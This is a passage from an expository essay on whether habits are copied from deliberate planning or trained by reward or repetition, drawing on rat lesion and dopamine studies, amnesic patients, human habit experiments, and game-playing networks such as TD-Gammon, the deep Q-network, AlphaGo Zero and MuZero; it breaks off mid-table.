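A rat might also plan for food in general, knowing that pressing produces something to eat but not whether it will be pellets or sugar. After an hour of eating sugar, it would still want pellets, so it might press either lever in the hope of getting them. Researchers who compare two specific foods could then mistake this plan for a habit. To rule this out, they would need to show that the brain-damaged rats press as much when they have no reason to want any food as when they are hungry. Even that test would be difficult to interpret,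 because hunger can make a rat perform a habit more vigorously as well as give it a goal.

It is harder to argue that the rats planned briefly at the start, trained a habit, and then lost the ability to plan. Fifty rewards on Killcross and Coutureau's schedule took several hundred presses, so the rats had time for some early planning. But healthy rats were still sensitive to devaluation after fifty rewards, so a damaged planning system would have had to train a dominant habit sooner than an intact one does.

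Another limitation is that each group of rats lost only part of the circuit, and other regions that help animals evaluate outcomes, such as the orbital prefrontal cortex, were undamaged. This is a smaller problem than in the maze experiments, because damage at several points in the goal-directed circuit produces the same failure. If the surviving regions could plan the presses by themselves, devaluation should have affected the rats' pressing more.

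In healthy rats, the goal-directed system can contribute to habits without strengthening them directly. A rat that wants food presses more often, and each press is another chance for reward to strengthen the habit. Perez and Dickinson's model works in roughly this way. It adds the outputs of a goal-directed system, which depends on the correlation between rates of pressing and reward, and a habit system, which depends on rewards that closely follow a press.

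The lesion results don't fit well with the idea that the goal and habit systems simply add their effects on pressing. If they did, removing one should slow the pressing, but Killcross and Coutureau saw no reliable slowing after either kind of damage. The infralimbic and prelimbic groups learned to press the first lever equally fast. The rats with infralimbic damage seemed to rely on goals throughout, and those with prelimbic damage on habits, so each system may be able to compensate for the loss of the other. However, with seven rats in one group and ten in the other, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

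### Planning without a hippocampus

The lever experiments also change what researchers can conclude from amnesic patients. In 2000, Corbit and Balleine found that rats with hippocampal lesions still pressed a lever less for a devalued food. If the same is true of people, someone with amnesia may still be able to plan simple actions without relying on conscious memory.

E.P., for example, may have slowly learned that turning over the key leads to the word "correct", even though he couldn't recall learning it. Each time he saw the key and the comb, he could have chosen the key for that reason. Unlike a plan held in working memory, this plan would not have disappeared when he went home, so it could have trained a habit over several months. His failure to sort the objects is some evidence against this, because knowing the outcomes should have helped him choose in a new way. But without a devaluation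 test, we can't rule it out.

Amnesic patients did badly in the games with symbols and cartoon figures, and Corbit and Balleine's finding also makes it less likely that the cause was the loss of a planner that trains habits.

In 2020, Laura Bradfield and colleagues found that goal-directed pressing in rats does depend on the upper part of the hippocampus, but only for a short time after the rats first learn the task. During that period, the pressing also depends on the surroundings. A rat may at first remember that pressing the lever produced food in a particular box, and later know that pressing it produces food in general.

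This could help explain why Kosaki's rats ignored devaluation in the maze. They had no hippocampus, and they were tested after only about 29 trials, when planning may still have depended on it. If so, two things that could have trained the maze habit were both impaired as it formed: the rats' map of the room and their knowledge of what each turn led to. That would make the rats a better counterexample than they first appeared. But the early period may not last equally long in a maze and a lever box.

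The implications for amnesic patients are uncertain. Patients might be unable to plan in the first session but able to after weeks of practice. They may also differ from rats, since Vikbladh's patients planned less than healthy people in the two-step task.

### Attempts to create habits in healthy people

Experimenters have found it surprisingly difficult to train habits in healthy people, who ought to provide the best evidence about how ordinary habits form. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days pressed more for the unwanted snack than those who had trained for one day. For years this was the only demonstration that long practice makes people insensitive to a reward's loss of value.

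de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce such an effect, carried out between 2011 and 2016. All five failed. Two of them repeated Tricomi's task. Another used a game in which people earn rewards and then have to stop responding for some of them. In the remaining two, people practised avoiding a shock or a loud noise.

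Seventy-four students took part in the shock experiment. A white rectangle on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the student could prevent by pressing the left pedal within three quarters of a second. The right side worked the same way, and a rectangle in the middle meant that no shock was coming. One group practised with each signal twice, and the other group 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the student that this wrist was safe. A person acting from habit should still have pressed the pedal for that wrist, but longer practice didn't make these presses more common.

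The samples were larger than Tricomi's. Judging by the size of the original effect, 16 people in total would be enough to detect it, and de Wit and colleagues aimed for at least 24 in each group. Thirty-three repetitions of a response may still be far too few, since someone who locks the front door every morning does so more often than that in two months.

*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) raises the same possibility, that a measurable habit may take weeks or months of repetition. Practice in these experiments made people report that their responses felt more automatic, and those who reported this made more slips, but practice had no detectable effect on habitual responding. These reports may therefore reflect something that the devaluation test doesn't detect, or they may partly reflect how people think practice ought to feel.

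Newer attempts have not removed the difficulty. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) describes three experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of extra training cut back as much as people with less training. This test differs from one that devalues the reward, because participants could experience the new consequences of pressing during the test. A cached policy that learns quickly from reward could therefore also have reduced their pressing. The result shows that the extra training hadn't made the response rigid, but it doesn't show that people were planning each press.

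*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the experimenter hasn't devalued the outcome enough. Someone who has eaten a lot of crisps may keep pressing for them because they still want a few more. This criticism applies to the snack procedure that Tricomi's team used. Killcross and Coutureau had guarded against the problem in rats by checking how much of each food the animals would still eat.

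Habits show more clearly when people have little time to think. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had volunteers practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols over four days, then changed the correct keys for some of the symbols. People gave the new answers when they had enough time, but often gave the old ones when they had to respond within roughly 300 to 600 milliseconds. The old response had evidently survived, and people normally replaced it with the correct one before they moved.

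This helps to explain the earlier failures, because a test that gives people time to think mostly measures whether they can stop a habit rather than whether they have one. The finding also resembles the results from rats, in which one system could hide what the other had learned. But Hardwick's habits are poor evidence against the deliberation view, because a person can memorise a few pairings of symbols and keys and then practise them, as stage theories of skill describe.

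De Wit's shock task has the same limitation as evidence about where habits come from. The experimenters told the students beforehand which pedal prevented which shock. Even if the longer training had produced a habit, the habit would have started from instructions the students understood.

Very young children may learn differently. In 2008 Ulrike Klossek and colleagues had children aged about one and a half to four touch pictures on a screen to see short video clips. They then showed one clip repeatedly until the child lost interest. In a test without clips, children over two touched the picture for that clip less often, while younger children touched both pictures about equally.

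If the younger children were acting from habit, they had formed it before they showed any ability to choose according to what the pictures led to. That would reverse the order proposed by the deliberation view, and in healthy humans. But a toddler may instead understand what a picture does and find it hard to resist touching it, or may mix up the two clips. De Wit and colleagues similarly note that either weak goal-directed control or strong habits can lead adults with compulsive disorders to ignore devaluation. The toddlers' behavior shows that early actions don't always follow current goals, but the test can't establish how those actions arose.

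### How strong a counterexample the rats provide

The evidence for a cached policy is better in the rats with prelimbic damage than in any of the amnesic patients. The rats kept pressing the lever for food they would refuse if offered, in a test where they couldn't learn anything new about the food. Healthy rats with the same amount of practice pressed less, so weak devaluation doesn't explain the result.

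The evidence that these rats had no deliberative teacher is also unusually good, although it isn't complete. They might still have had a crude plan to get any kind of food, or a planner somewhere else in the brain that could train a habit but could not make the rat respond to devaluation. The second possibility would preserve the claim that every habit has a deliberative teacher, but the planner would need enough information to choose the right action and yet have no visible effect when that information mattered. No behavioural test could detect such a planner, so one could be proposed for any habit.

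Reward very probably caused some of the learning. The rats with prelimbic damage pressed the less practised lever about twice a minute in their first session on its ratio schedule and about seven times a minute in the last. Repetition alone should mainly have strengthened whatever the rats did most, and at two presses a minute they must have spent most of their time doing something else. This argument is weaker for later training, when the rats pressed often enough for repetition to strengthen pressing. Killcross and Coutureau had no group that pressed equally often without reward, and such a group would be hard to create because rats that earn nothing soon stop pressing.

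It is less clear whether healthy rats form habits in the same way. They seem to use the outer striatum for habits, and damage to the goal-directed circuit doesn't noticeably slow learning. But that circuit is intact in healthy rats during training, and it could contribute to learning even if it isn't necessary.

*Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) offers some evidence from rats with no brain damage. Three groups trained on an interval schedule for two, eight or 16 days. Only the eight-day group pressed less when the food had been devalued. The two-day group pressed regardless of the food's value, so rats seem to start taking that value into account later, and then stop doing so with further training. Early pressing was not specific to one lever, so it may have been a general tendency to press things where food arrives rather than a habit of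 pressing a particular lever. Even so, these rats started responding for reward before they showed any sign of goal-directed choices that a habit could copy.

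## Habits trained by dopamine, by reward or by repetition

Rats with damage to the brain circuit for pursuing goals still learned to press a lever. If reward taught them directly, each food pellet must have triggered a brain signal that changed what the rat did next. Most researchers think that signal is dopamine, and they have tested the idea by activating dopamine neurons directly. A competing theory is that repetition forms habits, and reward matters only because it affects what an animal repeats.

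### An error that moves from the reward to the cue

For tasks with several steps, *temporal-difference learning* computes the reward prediction error as

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the learner's estimate of future reward from situation s onward, s′ is the next situation, and r is any reward received on the way there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step the learner adds αδ to V(s). It can do this without waiting for the trial to end or working out what will happen, because the stored value V(s′) already estimates the reward still to come.

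Suppose a monkey sees a light, touches a lever and gets juice worth 1. Let γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and let all the estimates start at zero. The light comes on at unpredictable moments, so the value of waiting for it stays near zero. The errors are then:

| | Light comes on | Monkey touches lever | Juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second trial | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Third trial | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
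| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this error with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys doing such a task. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their normal rate at the moment it should have arrived.

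A signal like this is all that direct reinforcement needs, but a recording can't show that the animal learns from it.

### Switching the signal on

The first causal evidence came by accident in the early 1950s. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) describes how Olds gave a rat brief electric shocks through an electrode in its brain and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. In 1954, Olds and Peter Milner reported that stimulating several brain regions reinforced behaviour. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* reports later findings that blocking dopamine disrupts this effect. With newer methods, mice will press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* mentions that some keep pressing even when they also get a foot shock.

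Those mice may have formed a habit, or they may have strongly wanted the stimulation. Self-stimulation shows that dopamine can replace food as a reward, but not whether the animal presses in order to get it.

*Neural mechanisms of reward-related motor learning* (Wickens, Reynolds and Hyland, 2003) describes a 2001 experiment in which John Reynolds and colleagues looked for the physical change behind this learning. Rats first learned to press a lever that stimulated the substantia nigra, where many dopamine neurons lie. The researchers then recorded from cells in the rats' striatum and found that this stimulation strengthened the cells' response to signals from the cortex. The response strengthened most in the rats that had learned to press fastest. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor prevented the strengthening. This is roughly what one would expect if dopamine strengthens links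 between situations and actions, although the connection with learning speed is only a correlation.

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) ran a more precise test in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. They taught rats to enter a port during a certain sound to get sugar solution, then added a light to the sound without changing the sugar. Rats normally learn little about the light, because the sound already predicts the sugar and leaves no prediction error to learn from. Psychologists call this *blocking*. In one group of rats, the researchers used a laser to activate dopamine neurons for one second as the sugar arrived. A second group got the same stimulation between trials, and a third had dopamine neurons that didn't respond to the laser.

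When the light later came on by itself, the first group spent more time at the port than the others on the first test trial. Over all three test trials, the difference was not quite statistically significant. In another experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sugar with water. Most rats soon lost interest, but those whose dopamine neurons fired along with the water kept hurrying to the port, and they were still quicker than the others the next day, when there was no stimulation.

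None of the maze and lever experiments held practice constant and varied only the reward. Steinberg's blocking experiment comes close, because the three groups behaved alike during training and differed mainly in whether a dopamine burst coincided with the sugar. The stimulation didn't make rats prefer the sugar that came with it, so it probably affected learning rather than the taste of the reward. It is less clear whether the light came to trigger a visit to the port or made the rats expect sugar.

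### Dopamine also teaches facts

In 2017 Melissa Sharpe and colleagues showed that a dopamine burst can teach an animal what to expect. They first taught rats that signal A came before signal X, with no food involved. Then they presented A together with a new signal, C, again followed by X. A already predicted X, so rats would normally learn little about C. For 18 of the rats, the researchers activated dopamine neurons just as X began. Afterwards they paired X with sugar pellets.

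When C came on alone, these rats went to the food cup, although C had never come with food. They went less often for a control signal, D, which had been trained the same way except that the burst came a couple of minutes too late. The 19 rats without working stimulation treated C and D alike. The researchers then put five of the stimulated rats off the pellets by making them ill, and these rats responded less to C than five others that still liked pellets. The dopamine burst had therefore taught the rats that C leads to X, and they used this knowledge to predict food and respond according to whether they wanted it.

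Later studies in rats support this. In the three experiments of *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, cues that came before a dopamine burst gained no value of their own but became linked to whatever followed them. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine release tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as reward.

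The human evidence complicates the argument from Parkinson's disease. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a study in which healthy people who took the Parkinson's drug L-dopa planned more in the two-step task, but their model-free choices didn't change. In another study, Parkinson's patients off their medication planned less than healthy people. If a shortage of dopamine also weakens planning, a Parkinson's patient who has trouble with the weather game doesn't necessarily have a damaged habit system.

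A dopamine burst is also an uncertain sign of direct reinforcement. V(s′) was a stored number in the monkey example, but a brain that can plan could also compute it. In the final test of Costa's experiment, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a lower part of the striatum, reflected a value that the rats had inferred. Deserno, Moran and colleagues (2021) report a related effect in people in *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*. If a planner's evaluations can enter the error signal, then dopamine can carry the results of deliberation into a cached policy, and a burst could reflect either direct reinforcement or distillation. Dopamine recordings therefore can't replace evidence from animals with a damaged planner.

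### Taking the reward out of the rule

The standard theory treats habits as model-free reinforcement learning. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that this fits badly with an older idea, which William James held and Wood and Neal revived, that people form habits by repeating an action whether or not it pays. In 2019 Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig turned the idea into a model in *Habits Without Values*. Its habit system follows a rule like this one:

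H(a) ← H(a) + α(c(a) − H(a))

H(a) is the strength of the habit of taking action a in the current situation, and c(a) is 1 for the action the learner just took and 0 for all others. The rule has no reward term. It has the same form as the distillation rule, z(a) ← z(a) + η(p\*(a) − π(a)), but uses the learner's own last action instead of the teacher's recommendation.

Under such a rule, if the learner presses the right-hand button with probability p, each press changes H(right) by α(p − H(right)) on average. If something else makes the learner press right 80% of the time, H(right) moves towards 0.8. But if the habit alone determines the choice, p equals H(right) and the average change is zero. A learner that starts with no preference may still drift into always pressing one button, but it is no more likely to settle on the correct button than on the wrong one.

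The two kinds of learner differ most clearly after a mistake. Suppose H(right) and Q(right) are both 0.5, α is 0.5, and pressing the right-hand button wins nothing. The delta rule lowers Q(right) to 0.25, while the repetition rule raises H(right) to 0.75.

There is some evidence that people learn habits through repetition. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. More frequent responses became stronger habits, and the strength of these habits was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. The modelling in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* also favoured an account in which habits grow only through repetition. But the failed attempts to create habits in healthy people suggest that repetition may change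 what people tend to do without making them ignore what they want.

### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

The term c(a) − H(a) is an *action prediction error*, which is large when the learner does something it seldom does in that situation. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) found a dopamine signal in mice that behaves much like this error. A thirsty mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, and went left or right for water depending on the tones.

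In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed reward, roughly as the recordings from monkeys would suggest. In the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, dopamine rose when the mouse set off towards one side, however much water it expected or received. This rise shrank as the mouse learned the task and grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, which meant the mouse was making an old movement in a new situation.

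The researchers then triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice made certain choices. This had no effect on the choice under way, but over a session the mice became biased towards the side they had been choosing when the dopamine was released. They did not seek out the stimulation, so it didn't seem to be acting as a reward. If habits form through repetition, something must make an action slightly more likely to be repeated without making it pleasant or valuable, and the dopamine seemed to do this.

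Greenstreet and colleagues destroyed the tail of the striatum in some mice before training. These mice still learned, but more slowly and less well. In intact mice, silencing cells there had no effect early in training, but did so consistently once a mouse was getting more than about 65% of its choices right. The researchers reproduced this pattern with a model that combines a system trained by reward prediction errors with a repetition system trained by action prediction errors. On its own, the repetition system kept choosing left and right equally often. The reward system could learn the task alone, but the two together learned it faster. For the repetition system to take over, the researchers had to let the reward system's action tendencies fade once rewards stopped being surprising, an assumption they based on earlier work on the striatum.

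In this model, the repetition system copies a teacher that is itself a cached policy learned from reward. A habit can therefore be copied from actions that were chosen without deliberation.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum may not signal only actions. Other laboratories have found that it responds to threats such as a puff of air, and Greenstreet's team saw such responses in the same mice. The team suggests that two groups of dopamine neurons may be involved. It didn't test whether well-trained mice would keep choosing correctly when they no longer wanted the water.

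### People who repeat their mistakes

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, looked for evidence of the repetition rule in how people handle errors. She analysed seven datasets with a total of 594 participants. In six of the datasets, people learned which of three keys went with each picture, and the feedback was always truthful. Each block had two to six pictures, and each picture appeared about 10 to 15 times. People can keep the answers for two or three pictures in mind but mostly can't for six, so with six their choices should depend more on a slower kind of learning.

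Each picture has two wrong keys. Someone who has pressed one of them several times and learned from the result should tend to press the other when making another mistake. People did this when a block had few pictures, but in blocks of six the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that had blocks that large. In two datasets, people's late errors in the larger blocks were more often repeats than new ones.

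Collins compared models that combine working memory with a second, slower process. When that process followed the delta rule, the model predicted that people would go on avoiding their old mistakes even with six pictures. This was true even of versions in which it learned nothing from wrong answers, because working memory still helped a little. The best model in all six datasets replaced the delta rule with this one:

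H(a) ← H(a) + α(1 − H(a))

The learner applies it to whichever key it pressed, whether or not that key was correct. The same kind of model also performed best on the seventh dataset, in which 34 people received feedback that was sometimes misleading.

By itself, this habit process learns nothing useful. Collins simulated it choosing between two options for 50 trials, and it stayed at chance however often the better option was rewarded. But when Collins gave half the weight in each choice to a crude memory of each option's last result, the habit process came to favour the better option and looked much like a reward learner. Researchers could therefore have mistaken habit for reward learning, or the reverse, in many experiments with two options. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, also question whether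 a few running estimates of reward can explain how people choose.

Collins's results don't show that people lack a system that learns from reward. A model with working memory, habit and the delta rule could also reproduce the errors, although it didn't fit better than the simpler model. Outcomes also affect the habit process in her best model. Giving an answer strengthens the habit of giving it again even when the answer is wrong, but more slowly than when it is right. The task may also favour working memory, since the pictures were easy to name, the blocks were short, and the instructions explained how everything worked.

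### The chooser behind the repetition

If habits copy whatever a person does often, their origin depends on what chose the actions while the habits formed. A healthy adult learning to drive chooses many of those actions deliberately. The learner thinks "mirror, signal", does it a few hundred times, and the repetition rule records the result. The habit system ends up with a policy that the reasoning produced, without ever receiving the reasoning itself. This is effectively distillation, and it supports the claim about healthy adults without requiring a special channel between planner and habit.

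*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a habit system that resembles the repetition models but learns from the full set of probabilities with which the controlling system chooses, rather than from single actions. If a planner would choose an action 80% of the time, this system receives the target 0.8 at once, while a repetition learner receives a string of ones and zeros that averages 0.8. Both approach the same policy, but the repetition learner does so more noisily.

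The repetition rule, however, would strengthen an action equally whether it came from a plan, a whim, a reflex, imitation or a tendency trained by reward. A defender of the universal claim therefore also needs to show that the repeated action was always chosen through deliberation. The rats with damaged goal-directed circuits are evidence against that, because reward seems to have shaped their pressing without a plan.

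### Learning from the word "correct"

The repetition account has the same problem with E.P. and G.P., who learned eight object pairs without remembering the lessons. Some process in them must have responded to the word "correct" and shifted their choices towards the right objects.

It could have been a memory that lasted only moments. Suppose a patient still remembers the last result for a pair on a fraction w of trials and uses it to choose correctly. On the other trials he follows a habit that is right with probability H. His overall chance of being right is w + (1 − w)H, so the repetition rule changes H on average by

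α(w + (1 − w)H − H) = αw(1 − H)

With α = 0.1 and w = 0.1, H rises from 50% to 89% over 150 presentations, about as many as E.P. had before he first scored 95%. Memory would have had to help on only one trial in ten, and his score in the first session would have been about 55%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. On this explanation, the patients learn as Collins's volunteers do, but more slowly. Their habits would come from repeating choices they remembered as correct, though picking an object because it was right a minute ago barely counts as deliberation.

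The monkeys studied by Malamut and colleagues are a problem for this explanation. They learned from seeing each pair once a day, so a memory that lasts minutes couldn't have guided them. But their memory loss may have differed from that of the two men.

Alternatively, the word "correct" may have worked as a reward. Dopamine neurons respond to cues that predict something good, and most people have heard "correct" together with approval since childhood. A reward-trained system could then have guided the patients' choices while a repetition system recorded them, as in Greenstreet's model. The patients would then be a case of direct reinforcement, and repetition would explain little except perhaps some of their rigidity when they had to sort the objects. Nobody has measured whether a printed word sets off a dopamine burst in patients like these.

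The feedback might also have controlled how strongly each repetition counted. Let the habit move by a fraction α₊ after "correct" and α₋ after "incorrect". If the habit does all the choosing, its average change is

H·α₊(1 − H) − (1 − H)·α₋H = (α₊ − α₋)H(1 − H)

This is zero when the two rates are equal and positive when the rate for "correct" is higher. With rates of 0.03 and 0.015, a habit that starts at 50% reaches roughly 90% after 150 presentations. The best-fitting version of Collins's model allows the rates to differ in this way. But if the outcome determines which habit prevails, the rule is still Thorndike's law of effect, even if it doesn't use values.

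The patients' habits would be copies of deliberation in the full sense only if the two men had chosen each object because they expected it to lead to "correct".

Two changes to the experiment would help decide between these explanations. One is to add the devaluation test that Bayley's team didn't run, which would identify patients who were choosing objects for the sake of the word. The other is to show each pair only once a day. Patients who depend on a memory that fades within minutes should then learn nothing.

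## Game-playing networks trained by reward and by search

It is hard to be sure that no deliberation helped to train a habit in a patient or a rat, but one can read a computer program's code to see whether deliberation was built into its training. If the program searches through possible moves and trains a network to copy the results, the network learns from deliberation. If nothing in the code works out what actions lead to, the network at least started without deliberation to learn from. Programmers have built game-playing networks both ways and have sometimes compared them on the same games.

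### Backgammon and Atari from reward alone

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network looks at a position and estimates how the game will end. On each turn, the program scores every position it could legally reach with its roll of the dice, and moves to the best one. It then adjusts the network's weights w:

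w ← w + α(Y(t+1) − Y(t)) Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k)

Y(t) is the estimate at time t, so the bracket is a temporal-difference error like the one in the dopamine recordings. ∇Y(k) is the change in the weights that would most increase the estimate for an earlier position k, and the sum runs over all positions so far. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. If the estimate jumps from 0.5 to 0.6 and λ is 0.5, the position just before the jump gets the full correction, the one before that gets half, and the one before that a quarter. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y(t+1).

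At first the weights were random, and a game could last several thousand moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had picked up elementary tactics such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version that saw only how many pieces stood at each location played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from recorded games between experts, with the help of features that Tesauro had designed by hand. When he gave the same features to the self-taught network, it became much stronger than Neurogammon. This version lost only 13 points over 51 games against three of the world's best players. (Later versions came closer still, but they also had a short search.)

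Backgammon may suit training by reward unusually well, because the randomness of the dice exposes even a poor player to many different positions. Still, a network trained by reward alone learned expert judgment in a complicated game, without copying an expert or a deep search.

TD-Gammon still used the rules to see what each move would lead to. The deep Q-network, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, did without even that. Its input was the last few frames of an Atari video game, and its output was a value for each joystick action. After taking action a in situation s and reaching situation s′, it moved its estimate according to this rule:

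Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

The maximum is over all actions b available in the new situation. Because the network assigns values to actions rather than to the positions they lead to, it can choose an action without a model of what each action does.

Mnih's team trained a new network on each of 49 games, and the networks reached human level or better on 29. Lake and colleagues point out that this took 200 million frames per game, or about 924 hours of play, while the professional player used for comparison had practised each game for about two hours. The networks did worst in games that required long sequences of steps. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes, the network got less than 10% of the professional's score. Two of Lake's co-authors matched or beat the professional's average after watching two minutes of expert play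 and practising for at most 20 minutes. By 2016, improved networks had reached 96% of the professional's score, but they still needed hundreds of hours of play. Programs have since learned many Atari games from far less play.

### A memory that is not a planner

The deep Q-network stored past moves and their results in a *replay buffer* and trained on random samples from it. Each frame was sampled about eight times on average. Replay is a little like the imagined moves in Dyna.

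Suppose the player once jumped from floe A to floe B, then stepped left and drowned. In a later game it reached B from a different floe, stepped right and won a point. With α = 0.5, the value of stepping right from B is now 0.5, while the value of jumping from A to B is still zero. If the program replays the old jump from A with γ = 0.9, the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the value of that jump rises to 0.225. The network now favours the jump, although the player has never earned a point after making it.

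Replay is close to inference, but it doesn't involve predicting what would happen. The buffer can return only moves the program has made and what followed them, so it can't supply the result of an untried move, and the program doesn't consult it when choosing. The difference from planning is small, however, because the model in Sutton's maze program also began as a record of where each move had led. Even so, calling replay deliberation would stretch the word about as much as applying it to a patient's silent rehearsal of the last result.

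### Copying a search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), learned Go by a version of expert iteration, the method that Anthony and colleagues had applied to Hex. A single network took a position and produced a probability p for each move and an evaluation v of the position, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each simulation followed promising or little-explored moves until it reached a new position, used the network to evaluate it, and updated the average evaluations of the moves leading there. The more often the search had tried a move, the higher the probability π it assigned to that move.

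The program then trained the network to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is 1 if the player went on to win and −1 if it lost. The middle term is the distillation loss, with the search as the teacher, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

Suppose the network gives each of two moves a probability of 0.5 and evaluates the position at 0.2. The search gives the first move a probability of 0.7. The player makes that move and eventually loses, which counts as −1. The squared error of the evaluation is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, so training lowers the evaluation. But training also raises the probability of the first move towards 0.7, because the part of the loss function that trains the move probabilities doesn't include the game's result. Training only on results would have made the losing move less likely.

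AlphaGo Zero's policy was trained to imitate its search, but the search produced good training targets partly because it judged positions with cached evaluations learned from reward, in this case wins and losses. Neither the deliberation view nor its rival describes this arrangement very well.

After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver's team later trained a larger version for 40 days and measured how much it depended on searching during play. They used the Elo scale, on which a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four. The full program scored 5,185. The network alone, always playing the move it rated most probable, scored 3,055, so it would almost never beat the full program. But its score was close to the 3,144 of the program that had used search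 to beat the European champion in 2015. Training had put much of what search can find into the network's policy, but searching during play still made the program much stronger.

### Comparing the two on the same games

*Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether networks trained by search could beat those trained by reward. The planner usually simulated 10,000 sequences of up to 300 steps each before every move. This was much too slow for real-time play, so the researchers recorded the planner's choices over 800 games and trained a network to predict them. The network had essentially the same design as an early deep Q-network from 2013. In the best version, partly trained networks played most of the games while the planner labelled each situation with the move it would have made. This gave the network training examples from the kinds of situations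 that its own mistakes led to.

| Average score | Trained by reward | Trained by search | The search itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 5,388 | 7,233 |
| Breakout | 168 | 215 | 406 |
| Enduro | 470 | 601 | 788 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 13,189 | 18,850 |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 2,701 | 3,257 |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 670 | 2,354 |

The search-trained network scored higher than the reward-trained network in every game except Pong, where both were nearly perfect. The comparison was uneven because the planner had access to the game's internal memory and could test moves without affecting the actual game, while the reward-trained network received only the screen images and could not take back its moves. Mnih's 2015 network also improved on the 2013 one.

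The copies also reproduced one of the planner's weaknesses. In Seaquest, a submarine earns a large reward for bringing six divers to the surface, but collecting them takes longer than the planner could look ahead, so neither the planner nor the network acted to save divers. Inherited mistakes like this may be a sign of distillation in learners whose code nobody can read, because a habit that came from a planner should tend to fail where the planner fails.

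Anthony and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in Hex, using the same network design for both. The reward-trained network used REINFORCE, a method that makes moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. Expert iteration produced stronger networks faster and improved them more steadily. The researchers attribute the steadiness to the search, which examines several replies to a move and so doesn't tailor its choices to one opponent. But both networks started from a policy distilled from an earlier search, so the experiment compares two ways of improving such a policy and gives little evidence about whether reward could have trained one from scratch.

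Experiments on MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, give a more detailed comparison. Unlike the earlier programs, which needed a perfect simulator of the rules, MuZero learned its own model of the game and used it to search (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues removed the search from different parts of MuZero and trained each version on eight tasks, including Go on a small board, Atari games and simulated robots. They scored each version on a scale from 0% (an untrained network) to 100% (the full program).

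| Where the program searched more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Only to compute targets for the policy | 68.5% |
| Only to choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and during the final test | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training. A policy trained with search kept about nine tenths of the full program's performance when the search was removed, although performance fell further in Go and in a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. This is good evidence that distilling search into a policy works well when a planner is available.

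In the version in the table's third row, the search helped in a different way. It chose the moves but didn't supply the policy's targets, so it improved learning by leading the program into more useful situations. A healthy rat's goal-directed system may speed up its lever-pressing habit in the same way, without the habit copying any plan.

Even the version in the first row used its learned model to look one step ahead, so 46.7% isn't the score of a purely reward-trained network. Hamrick and colleagues also found that searching two steps ahead was often nearly as useful as searching much further, even in Go. They suggest that some tasks may not need a model for strong final performance.

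### The price of each method

Search-trained networks often need fewer real games, but someone has to supply a model or the program has to learn one.

| | What trained the policy or evaluation | Real play | What the program could consult |
|---|---|---|---|
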